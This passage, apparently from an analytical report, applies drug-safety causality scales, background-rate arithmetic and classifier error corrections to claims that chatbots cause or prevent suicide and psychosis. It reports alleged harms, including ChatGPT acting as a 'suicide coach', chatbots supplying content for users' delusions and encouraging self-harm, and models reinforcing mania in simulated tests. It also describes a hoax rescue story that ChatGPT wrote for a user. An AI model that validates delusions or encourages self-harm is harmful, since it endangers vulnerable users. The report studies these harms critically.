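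The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, assigns points to the answers to ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, lists the questions and the scoring. An answer of "don't know" always scores zero. The last column shows how each question applies to chatbots.

| Question | Yes | No | Applied to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
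| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | Two detailed published reports are enough |
| Did the event follow exposure? | +2 | −1 | Needs the date of the first symptoms |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | No answer is possible after a death |
| Did it return on resuming? | +2 | −1 | A relapse may have led the person to resume |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Usually yes for suicide or psychosis |
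| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Ordinary users have no placebo |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Did severity change with dose? | +1 | 0 | Distress may cause heavier use |
| Was there a similar reaction before? | +1 | 0 | Needs the person's history with chatbots |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Hospital or death records |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

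Suppose a man with bipolar disorder becomes delusional after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot. He recovers in hospital without his phone and falls ill again after reopening the app. His case scores 2 points for timing, 1 for improving on stopping, 2 for relapsing on return, 1 for getting worse with heavier use and 1 for medical records. It loses 1 point because his disorder could explain the episode, which leaves a total of 6, or "probable".

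But the illness could produce the same pattern by itself. A manic episode can keep someone awake and typing all night, treatment can end both the episode and the typing, and a relapse can bring both back. This could explain the four points he scored for stopping, resuming and dose. Without those points he scores 2, which is rated "possible".

Even trained assessors can disagree about a Naranjo score. When three of its creators rated 63 cases, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.64 and 0.71. In a later study of 225 suspected liver injuries, two reviewers agreed on only 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. With a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. A scale designed for chatbots might therefore work better than one borrowed from medicine, but someone would have to test it. Until then, two people should rate each report separately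 and record their reasons.

### Where the criteria break down

Timing is weak evidence when someone uses a chatbot constantly. If someone talks to a chatbot every day, anything that happens to them will happen within a day of a conversation. *Speaking of Suicide* cites a study in which about 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the week before. With almost 50,000 suicides a year, that would be about 5,000 deaths within a week of an appointment, but the timing alone wouldn't show that the appointments caused them.

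The distress may also have come before the chatbot use. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had started using it because they were lonely, and 5 because of problems such as anxiety, depression or phobias. One had "crippling depression" when he began. A reviewer who knows only when someone first opened the app can't tell whether it made them ill or they opened it because they were ill.

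This reverse causation also makes the question about dose harder to answer. A doctor usually decides whether to raise a drug's dose, but chatbot users decide how much to use the chatbot. They may use it more as they become more distressed, so heavy use and severe symptoms would go together even if the chatbot had no effect. A timestamped log can help show which came first. If a woman's use tripled in March and her messages first showed paranoid ideas in May, that is stronger evidence against the chatbot than if the ideas had come first. It isn't conclusive, because early symptoms such as insomnia can appear well before anyone recognises an illness.

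In pharmacovigilance, seeing what happens when the exposure stops is called dechallenge. The result is hard to interpret even if the person survives. If a delusion fades after a hospital admission, medication and sleep may be the reason. People may also stop using a chatbot because they are getting better.

Sometimes the company makes the change, which at least means the user didn't choose the timing. In 2023 Replika cut off erotic role-play, and many users said losing it pushed them into a crisis. According to 404 Media, moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted crisis hotlines. That users got worse could be a positive dechallenge, a sign that the app had protected them, but the loss itself could also have caused the harm. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on changes to AI companions, includes a study in which Replika users described grief and "losing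 a lifeline". Users would feel that way whether the app had been keeping them safe or had only made them dependent on it.

A death makes dechallenge impossible. *LLMs and mental health* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) discusses Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". A court can read his conversations, but nobody can find out whether he would have recovered if he had stopped using ChatGPT. WHO-UMC's "probable" category requires a reasonable response to stopping, so under a strict reading no death could be rated above "possible", however bad the conversation was. On the Naranjo scale a death could score at most 8 points, which is short of "definite", unless the link became so well known that assessors could award the rechallenge points without a rechallenge. These limits come from the design of the scales, so they are not evidence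 that chatbots are harmless.

It would be unethical for a doctor to attempt a rechallenge by sending a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether the delusions return. But some people go back on their own, and their logs may show whether the symptoms or the conversations restarted first. The comparison with the first episode is weaker if the developer has since replaced the model.

Reviewers can easily find another possible cause in almost every case of suicide or psychosis. Under the Naranjo instructions, a factor that makes someone more susceptible does not count as an alternative cause. A history of depression may have made a person more vulnerable to a chatbot's encouragement, or it may have led to their death without the chatbot contributing. Reviewers should state which role they think it played and why, because the answer can change the score by three points.

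The last criterion is whether the event is a plausible effect of the product. For a "certain" rating, WHO-UMC requires an event that points to the drug by its nature, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a second dose. Suicide and psychosis both existed long before chatbots, so neither can meet this standard. Unlike drugs, however, chatbots leave a written record of what they contributed. If a man believes he has discovered a new force, and its invented name first appears in one of the chatbot's messages, the chatbot supplied part of his delusion, though he might have developed a different one without it.

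### What "it saved my life" means

A person who says a chatbot saved their life is making a counterfactual claim. They believe that without the chatbot they would have attempted suicide, that nothing else would have stopped them, and that the attempt would have killed them. A parent who says a chatbot killed their son is likewise claiming that he would have lived without it.

People can be wrong about what they would have done. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* quotes a psychiatrist who warns that asking patients about their intentions is inadequate because some are not aware of their own mental state and others hide it. Experts are not good at predicting what someone would do either. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which as few as 5.5% of the people flagged by clinical risk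 scales went on to do what the scales predicted.

The software engineer's story has evidence on both sides. Before she wrote to ChatGPT, she had been setting an alarm to go off every 180 seconds and trying to survive until the next one. This shows how much danger she was in, but also that she had a way of getting through the day, which had worked until she decided to die. Her account is an anonymous essay, so it is "unassessable". If records confirmed it, "possible" would be a fair rating, and some reviewers might choose "probable".

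An interviewer could learn more by asking what she had decided, when she had planned to act, who else she spoke to that day, and what happened afterwards. Open questions are better than "How did ChatGPT stop you?", which assumes that it did. The interviewer could also ask whether she thinks the chatbot was the only reason she survived or one of several. Messages she wrote during the crisis are stronger evidence than a later essay because she had not yet formed a story about what happened.

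### Thirty remarks in a survey of Replika users

The best-known claim that a chatbot prevents suicide comes from a survey by Maples and colleagues. They recruited 1,006 students by email from a list of Replika users. Participants were at least 18 and had used the app for more than a month. They spent 40 to 60 minutes on the survey, which included 13 open questions about their lives and Replika, and received a $20 gift card. Thirty of them volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life", perhaps more than once.

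The thirty remarks have three strengths as evidence. The researchers did not ask about suicide, so they did not prompt participants to bring it up. The participants answered in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so they had not read dozens of articles about chatbots saving lives. Unlike forum posts, the remarks also have a known denominator.

The remarks were unprompted, but the survey asked people what Replika had done for them, which invites them to think of benefits. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, reports from an organised survey are solicited, and each needs a causality assessment. Maples and colleagues sorted the answers by theme and did not investigate the thirty cases individually.

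The recruitment left out the people most likely to have had a bad experience. Anyone who stopped using Replika within a month was ineligible, and users who had since deleted the app had less reason to respond. Anyone who had died could not take part, so the survey could not detect a suicide that Replika had contributed to. According to 404 Media, a Reddit user posted an invitation from Replika itself to join "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence".

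The study also had no comparison with people who didn't use Replika. Its "Comparison Group" was the other 976 Replika users. Comparing the thirty with them shows how the two groups differed, for example that the thirty reported depression more often (23% against 6%), but it can't show what would have happened to the thirty without the app. Some of them might have found support elsewhere. Replika also sent people who mentioned suicide to a crisis line and used scripts that clinical psychologists had written, so even if the app did prevent a suicide, the language model might not have been the reason.

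The paper describes the effect inconsistently. The abstract says 3% of participants reported that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", meaning thoughts of suicide. The results say it stopped them from "attempting suicide", and the conclusion returns to ideation. These are very different effects, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

Maples and colleagues warned that because of selection bias and possible contrary evidence, the positive findings "must be further studied before drawing conclusions". Later accounts were less cautious. Carbonaro (2024) wrote for Euronews that chatbots "have been found to help struggling students avoid suicide". According to The Luddite, Maples later said in an interview that her work "actually has proven" that AI companions can halt suicidal ideation. Elbarbary and colleagues rated the survey as high concern for bias but still called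 its 3% a "direct benefit".

Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz argued in the same journal in November 2025 that the paper gave a misleading picture of Replika's users because it left out how Replika was marketed and used, including for romantic and sexual companionship. In SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, Zimmerman objects to the authors' "apparent willingness to take Replika's narrative at face value".

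Maples and colleagues replied that 50% of participants were men and 37% women, and that marketing from after the survey could not show who was using the app in 2021. They said they had limited their contact with the company to what their ethics board needed, and denied that Maples's own AI company, founded in 2023, had any financial connection to the research. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) noted in an *Author Correction* that the funding came from a Stanford seed grant.

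The proportion of men and women doesn't show why people used Replika. If many came for romance, the results might not apply to someone who opens ChatGPT in a crisis. The more serious problem is that even a perfect description of the users would not show what would have happened to them without the app.

The survey also treated benefit and harm differently. Its four outcome categories were all positive, ranging from companionship to not attempting suicide, and it listed a few negative comments separately. Other researchers looked for harm and found it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a forum study in which Replika users reported harassment and encouragement of self-harm.

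### How many deaths might the thirty remarks represent?

Thirty out of 1,006 is 3.0%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.030 ± 1.96 × √(0.030 × 0.970 / 1,006) = 0.030 ± 0.011

or about 2% to 4%. This range allows for random error, but not for the people who were missing or for mistakes about what Replika did.

To get from remarks to lives saved, suppose that all thirty were right that Replika stopped them. The number of deaths averted is then

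deaths averted = 30 × (share who would have attempted suicide) × (share of attempts that are fatal)

Neither share is known for this group. If between 10% and 100% would have made an attempt, and between 2% and 10% of attempts are fatal, the results are:

| Would have attempted | 2% of attempts fatal | 10% of attempts fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 deaths | 0.3 deaths |
| 50% | 0.3 deaths | 1.5 deaths |
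| 100% | 0.6 deaths | 3 deaths |

Those ranges are assumptions, but the product of the two shares can be checked against published figures. According to Elbarbary and colleagues, about 13.2 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in a year. Dividing the almost 50,000 US suicides in 2023 by that number gives about 0.4%, or 0.1 deaths among thirty people. For a group in much greater danger, using the 5.5% predictive value of the clinical scales as the risk of death gives 1.7 deaths. Both results fall within the table's range.

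The thirty remarks are therefore compatible with Replika having saved the lives of one or two of these students, or none. The number saved would be lower if some of the thirty would have stopped anyway, or if Replika only delayed an attempt. It would be higher if they were in more danger than the people the published figures are based on, or if Replika helped some of them survive several crises. It would be thirty if every one of them would otherwise have died.

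Applying the 3% to everyone magnifies these errors. Freethink's *AI chatbots may ease the world's loneliness* suggests that such a percentage could have an outsized influence "if applicable to the larger population". Maples and colleagues put Replika's users at almost 25 million, and 3% of that is about 750,000 people. If Replika had saved all their lives, it would have prevented more deaths than the 720,000 caused by suicide worldwide in 2023.

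The survey gives good reason to investigate. Thirty people, writing separately and without being asked about suicide, credited the same app with stopping them, and most of them may have been sincere. A follow-up could have asked each person for dates, the relevant conversations and an account of what else was happening at the time. Maples and colleagues said the data were available on reasonable request, but The Luddite's author says he asked in February 2024 and never heard back.

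### Hoaxes, and true stories that sound like them

In November 2024 a Reddit user wrote that his chest had felt tight while he was working at 2 a.m. He said ChatGPT urged him to seek help, so he drove to the emergency room, where doctors told him he was in the early stages of a heart attack. The post received more than 50,000 upvotes. BGR's *The Fake Story Of How ChatGPT Saved Someone's Life* reports that he had told ChatGPT to write the story and later confirmed that it was fake.

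The post was full of convincing small details, such as his embarrassment during the drive. Inventing such details used to take some effort, but a chatbot can now produce them in seconds, so they are very weak evidence unless someone can check them. AI detectors are not reliable either. When Rocky (2024), in *The author of the Reddit post “ChatGPT saved my life”*, ran the text through one, it gave only a 10% chance that AI had written it. The poster's link to the original chat, which matched the post, proved the hoax.

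A reviewer could have stopped much earlier, because the post named no patient, hospital or doctor. Hospitals keep records when they treat a heart attack, and a discharge summary with the patient's name covered would have been enough to confirm the basic event. Without one, a reviewer couldn't assess the report. Some journalists didn't wait for confirmation. Landes, for example, presented the case in *ChatGPT Saves Reddit User from Heart Attack, Highlighting AI's Healthcare Potential* as evidence that AI can be a first line of defence in an emergency.

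Similar stories may well be true. NDTV's *Man claims ChatGPT saved his life by diagnosing life-threatening illness* describes an anonymous Reddit user who felt extremely sore after a workout. ChatGPT told him to go to hospital because his symptoms matched rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. A workout could plausibly trigger this condition, and nothing in the story suggests he made it up. But without a record, the report still can't be rated above "unassessable".

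Named accounts are easier to check. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Lauren Bannon used ChatGPT to decide to ask for a thyroid antibody test. The investigation found thyroid cancer. Her chat history could confirm the advice, and her medical records could confirm the test and the diagnosis that followed. Few suicide rescues leave such records. But the records could not show how soon her doctors would have found the cancer without ChatGPT. Also, a company choosing stories for its own website has no reason to include those in which its chatbot's advice was wrong.

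Hoaxes can lead people to wrongly dismiss every report as anecdotal. The word describes how someone obtained the evidence, so an anecdotal report can still be true. If one rescue story in ten were invented, rejecting them all would discard nine honest reports for each hoax. Honest people also often provide no proof, since they may have deleted the conversation or may not want strangers to read what they wrote during a crisis.

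Reviewers also need to ask for the same evidence whether or not they like the story. If they want a discharge summary from a man who says ChatGPT saved him, they should want one from a family who say it put their son in hospital. A missing document leaves either report unconfirmed but doesn't make it unlikely. In the WHO-UMC system, "unlikely" is a separate category that requires a positive reason for doubt.

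An unconfirmed report is worth keeping because the missing information may turn up later, but the person who sent it can be hard to reach again. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments on ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* includes one response objecting that companies could not realistically follow up posts on websites they don't run. A support group or developer with its own reporting form can avoid this problem by asking at the start for permission to contact the person again, and for a copy of the conversation while the person still has it.

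## How many cases chance alone would produce

A reviewer can confirm every detail of a report and still be looking at a coincidence. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, many will die by suicide or become psychotic in any given year even if chatbots have no effect on either. The number to expect is

expected coincidental cases = users × background rate × time

Vaccine programmes use this calculation because millions of people receive the same product within weeks, and some of them would have fallen ill anyway. In late 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario vaccinated up to 5 million people against H1N1 flu. Researchers had linked a 1976 vaccine against a similar virus to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis, so any new case was likely to cause alarm. Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in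 Ontario*, took a background rate of 0.97 to 2.32 cases per 100,000 people a year and applied it to the six weeks after vaccination:

5 million × (0.97 to 2.32 per 100,000 a year) × 6/52 of a year ≈ 6 to 13 cases

The province received 7 reports. If the vaccine had been as risky as the one in 1976, it should have caused another 42 cases, so Deeks and colleagues saw no sign of an increase. Their conclusion depends on what share of cases was reported. If only 15% had been, which is typical for specific serious drug reactions, 7 reports would have meant about 47 cases. Reporting was probably much better than that during such a closely watched campaign. But the formula predicts events, so comparing its result with a count of reports is fair only if most events are reported.

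The background rate also has to come from people similar to the users. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, estimated that 7.71 coincidental cases of the same syndrome would occur in the six weeks after vaccinating 10 million people. That implies a rate of about 0.67 per 100,000 people a year. That rate would have given an expected count of about 4 cases in Ontario, so the 7 reports there might have looked like a warning.

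The Ontario calculation could cover only the six weeks in which the vaccine could plausibly have caused the disease. Chatbots have no such window, because many people use them every day for years. For a regular user, the time in the formula is the whole year.

### Suicide and psychosis among ChatGPT's users

An estimated 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, the latest year for which the World Health Organization has global estimates. That is a rate of 8.9 per 100,000, as IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) notes (IASP is the International Association for Suicide Prevention). Rounding the rate to 9 and using 900 million weekly users gives

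900 million × 9 per 100,000 a year × 1 year = 81,000 deaths

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide risk, about 81,000 of its users would die by suicide each year, or more than 220 a day. By September 2026, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). That many users would raise the expected number of deaths to about 90,000 a year.

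People start and stop using ChatGPT during the year, but this doesn't change the result much. If 900 million people have used it in the past week at any given time, and their suicide risk is average, about 81,000 a year will die by suicide within a week of using it.

The users' risk may not be average, however. Suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). Some countries are well outside that range, such as Lithuania, where Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026) puts the rate at 18.8. The global rate for men is 12.3, more than twice the 5.6 for women. A better calculation would split users by country, age and sex, apply the formula to each group and add up the results. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its users for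 outsiders to do this, but changing one assumption at a time shows how much it could matter:

| Assumption about the 900 million users | Rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the world average | 8.9 | 80,000 |
| 60% are men | 9.6 | 87,000 |
| 18% live in the US, the rest have the world average rate | 10.0 | 90,000 |
| Nobody is under ten | 10.7 | 96,000 |

The US row uses a rate of about 15 per 100,000, based on almost 50,000 deaths a year. The last row matters because the global rate's denominator includes children under ten, who make up about a sixth of the world's people and almost never die by suicide. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse, so the right rate can also change from year to year.

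Now suppose that ChatGPT changes its users' risk of suicide by 1%. That would mean about 810 more or fewer deaths a year. Either effect would matter enormously, but nobody could detect it from the total, because the background number isn't known to within 1%. If that number were known to be exactly 81,000, a complete count could reveal a difference of 810, since chance would usually move the yearly count by no more than about 570 (twice the square root of 81,000).

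Even the number of suicides worldwide is uncertain by much more than that. Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues (2025), in *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021*, estimated 746,000 deaths in 2021, 2.6% more than WHO's estimate. Their 95% uncertainty interval for the rate was 8.3 to 9.6 per 100,000, which would mean about 75,000 to 86,000 deaths a year among 900 million users.

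Poor records are a large part of the problem. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, about 61% of the world's suicides occur in countries where death registration isn't good enough to calculate a rate directly, so statisticians have to model it. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Death records for 2015 listed 303,541 suicides, and Weaver and colleagues added 75,149 to correct for this misclassification.

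Many of these errors stay the same from year to year, so comparing one year with the next would avoid some of them. But suicide rates also change for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. In the EU, the rate fell from 10.6 to 10.4 per 100,000 between 2022 and 2023, a drop of about 2%. In the Americas, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), it rose from 7.8 in 2000 to 9.2 in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

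Reports cannot fill the gap, because the 11 suicides that Freedenthal found in public accounts are only about one for every 7,000 that chance would produce among ChatGPT's users in a year. A chatbot could contribute to 810 deaths that mostly never come to light, or prevent 810 without anyone noticing the slightly lower total. It could also contribute to 2,000 deaths and prevent 2,000 others, in which case even a perfect count would show no change.

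The numbers for psychosis are larger. Estimates of how many people have a first episode each year vary with the place and the definition, but 25 per 100,000 is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, 900 million users would have 225,000 first episodes a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and a 1% change would be 2,250 episodes. In about six months, the Human Line Project received 102 reports consistent with delusions, while chance alone would have produced more than 110,000 first episodes among ChatGPT's users.

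Coincidence could therefore explain almost any single case in which a user became psychotic. It is a worse explanation when there is a log of the chatbot supplying part of the delusion, because the formula predicts how many users will fall ill but not how many of them will have such a log.

### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these groups.

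Out of 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has since updated its user count but apparently not these percentages. Applying them to today's billion users would be risky, because OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed.

The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT harmed the users they count. OpenAI didn't measure what came before the signs it looked for, so its figures include people who were already ill when they first opened the app. Futurism's *By the Numbers* nevertheless called the estimates perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that develop after a chatbot has validated a user's delusions. It also put the number of users confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, although 0.15% of the 800 million users it cited is 1.2 million.

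In a rough comparison, 0.15% is not obviously higher than the rate of suicidal thoughts we would expect without chatbots. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a year. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week, about 0.1% of adults would have them in any given week, and the real figure must be higher because many people have them in more than one week. The two percentages measure different things in different populations, so the comparison can't show that ChatGPT is harmless. But we should expect a high number of suicidal conversations on a product with this many users.

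OpenAI's figure also allows an estimate of how many suicides would occur soon after a ChatGPT conversation by chance alone. About 0.4% of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide die by suicide each year, on the figures used earlier for the Replika survey. If the 1.35 million people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a given week have the same risk, about 100 of them will die by suicide within the next week, which amounts to roughly 5,000 such deaths a year. The true number is probably higher, since people actively planning suicide are in more danger than most people who think about it. Thousands of families a year could therefore find a recent suicidal conversation on a dead relative's phone even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide.

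The same calculation produces far more coincidences for claims of rescue. If about 100 of the 1.35 million die within a week, more than 99.99% survive it, whether or not the chatbot helped. Every week, well over a million people could truthfully say that they told ChatGPT they were thinking of ending their lives and are still alive. Survival after such a conversation is therefore almost no evidence that the conversation saved anyone. The software engineer's account is stronger evidence because she described deciding to act and a reply that changed her mind.

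### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI can't have clinicians read billions of messages, so it relies on automated classifiers to find signs of a crisis. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. When a condition is rare, even a specificity slightly below 100% produces many false flags, because nearly everyone doesn't have the condition.

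Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With signs | 700 | 630 |
| Without signs | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

The classifier flags about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 630 of the 1,629 flags (39%) are correct. OpenAI also notes in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

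If the error rates are known, it's possible to work backwards from the share of users flagged. The flagged share is made up of true cases that the classifier catches and other users whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

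In the example, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.07%, which is the correct answer. The correction is simple, but it only works if the specificity is known very precisely. Here is what the same flagged share would imply if the true specificity were slightly different:

| True specificity | Corrected prevalence | Out of 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.126% | 1.13 million |
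| 99.9% | 0.070% | 630,000 |
| 99.85% | 0.014% | 130,000 |
| 99.8% | Below zero | Impossible |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 99.95% to 99.85% reduces the estimated prevalence by a factor of almost nine. A negative estimate would mean that the assumed specificity was wrong or that chance had affected the sample. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If sensitivity were 80% rather than 90%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.079% instead of 0.070%.

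A developer can have clinicians read random samples of conversations instead of assuming a specificity. Reading a few hundred flagged cases would show what share of flags are correct. Finding the cases the classifier missed is harder. In the example, it misses 70 people per million, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would usually contain one or none of them. By the rule of three, finding none in that sample would still allow a miss rate of up to 0.03%, almost half the prevalence the developer is trying to measure.

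The clinicians also have to agree on what counts as a delusion, and the clinicians who read the Human Line Project reports often disagreed about this. Two teams with different standards could produce very different prevalence figures from the same conversations.

OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity with its estimates, or say whether it had corrected for false flags. If 0.07% is the share flagged, the true share could be much lower. With 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, for example, the true share would be about 0.02%. It could also be higher than 0.07% if the classifiers missed many people who express their distress indirectly. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

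### Asking people about their friends

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found a way to estimate the rate of AI psychosis without access to any conversations. In 2025 he asked his readers to take a survey without telling them what it was about, and 4,156 responded. The main question was whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" covered the reader, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he assumed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends, which makes 150 people:

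4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 cases / 623,400 people ≈ 1 in 8,000

Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. For a stricter estimate, he read the descriptions of the cases. Sixty-six were clear enough to classify, and six of those did not seem psychotic. The other 60 divided as follows:

| Description | Cases |
|---|---|
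| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, but had only picked up odd beliefs | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

The last group was 10% of the 60, so Alexander put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. Among 900 million users, his two rates would mean 90,000 loosely defined cases a year or 9,000 strictly defined ones.

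Asking readers about their friends has an advantage over collecting volunteered reports because it provides a denominator. Each reader answers for everyone they know, including people who would never contact a journalist or a support group. Readers also didn't decide to take part based on the topic.

Alexander tested his assumption about the number of contacts by asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% of people have an identical twin and 1.2% are named Michael, compared with true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that 150 contacts is about right, but weaker evidence that readers would know about a psychosis. People know their friends' names, but they may not hear about a breakdown that a friend's family is hiding. If readers knew about only a third of cases, the loose rate would be about 1 in 2,700.

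The figure also covers everyone the readers know, including people who don't use chatbots. If only half of them use chatbots, the rate among users would be about 1 in 4,000. But "AI psychosis" was in the news in 2025, and readers may have applied the label to friends who only annoyed them with theories from ChatGPT. The loose rate counts cases broadly, since 35 of the 60 involved people who were already psychotic or had only acquired odd beliefs.

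The strict rate is based on six cases, so random variation alone makes the survey compatible with any rate from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 280,000. "No known risk factors" means only that the reader didn't mention any. A reader may not know that a co-worker has a brother with schizophrenia or has stopped taking medication.

Even if every answer were accurate, the reported cases could be coincidences. At a rate of 25 per 100,000 a year, about 156 of 623,400 people would have a first episode of psychosis by chance alone. If half used chatbots, about 78 of the episodes would be in chatbot users, many times more than the six strict cases. Some people developing psychosis will talk to a chatbot about their delusions, and a friend who sees those conversations may reasonably call it AI psychosis. The survey therefore estimates how often people notice cases that look like AI psychosis, not how often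 chatbots cause psychosis.

Alexander described his result as "an order-of-magnitude estimate in the total absence of any other attempt", and it works well as one. The rate of obvious AI-linked breakdowns is unlikely to be as high as 1 in 100 people a year, because his readers would then have reported thousands of cases instead of 77. To estimate how many breakdowns chatbots cause, a survey would also have to ask about psychosis in general and compare friends who use chatbots heavily with similar friends who don't.

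### Separating harm from exposure

A rising number of harmful events can mean that a product has become more dangerous or that more people are using it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately, then comparing how fast each has grown. In its main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which people in the US turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, the suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

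| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4 million conversations | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harm | 2.4 million conversations | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but the share of conversations that were harmful fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "Mitigating". Someone who looked only at the second row would conclude that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

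No one counted these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure. They first combined public figures on ChatGPT's users, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, which was OpenAI's estimate in October 2025. They applied this percentage to both years and to every other company's chatbot. Because the percentage is fixed, the estimated rise in exposure comes entirely from the rise in the number of users.

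Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm figures by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. They took that share from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which put it at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 2024 result is 60% of 4 million. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes from OpenAI's reported improvement, averaged over the months of 2025, and not from data on users.

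The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may be far too high. They rely on error rates from tests for which OpenAI chose difficult conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies. OpenAI says these rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often.

The trend could still be right if bad replies became less common at the same pace in ordinary use. Some evidence supports this for the October update. OpenAI estimated that bad replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real use since the August version, close to the 60% fall implied by the drop from 20% to 8%. But the larger drop, from 60% to 20% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, has no such check. When clinicians compared the October model directly with GPT-4o on hard conversations, they found only 52% fewer undesired replies, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% would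 be a fall of 87%.

Using the clinicians' result would change the totals but not the direction of the change. The 52% reduction they found would lower the share of bad replies from 60% to about 29%. If that was the share from August onwards, and the number of users grew steadily through the year, there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations in 2025 rather than 4 million, and harm per conversation would have fallen by about 29% rather than 44%. If the share of bad replies in ordinary use had not fallen at all, harm would have tripled along with exposure.

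All of these figures come from the company whose product is being examined. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. But independent tests support the general direction of the figures. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. In results published in August 2026, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide. These percentages don't measure ordinary use either, because the users were simulated and many represented difficult cases.

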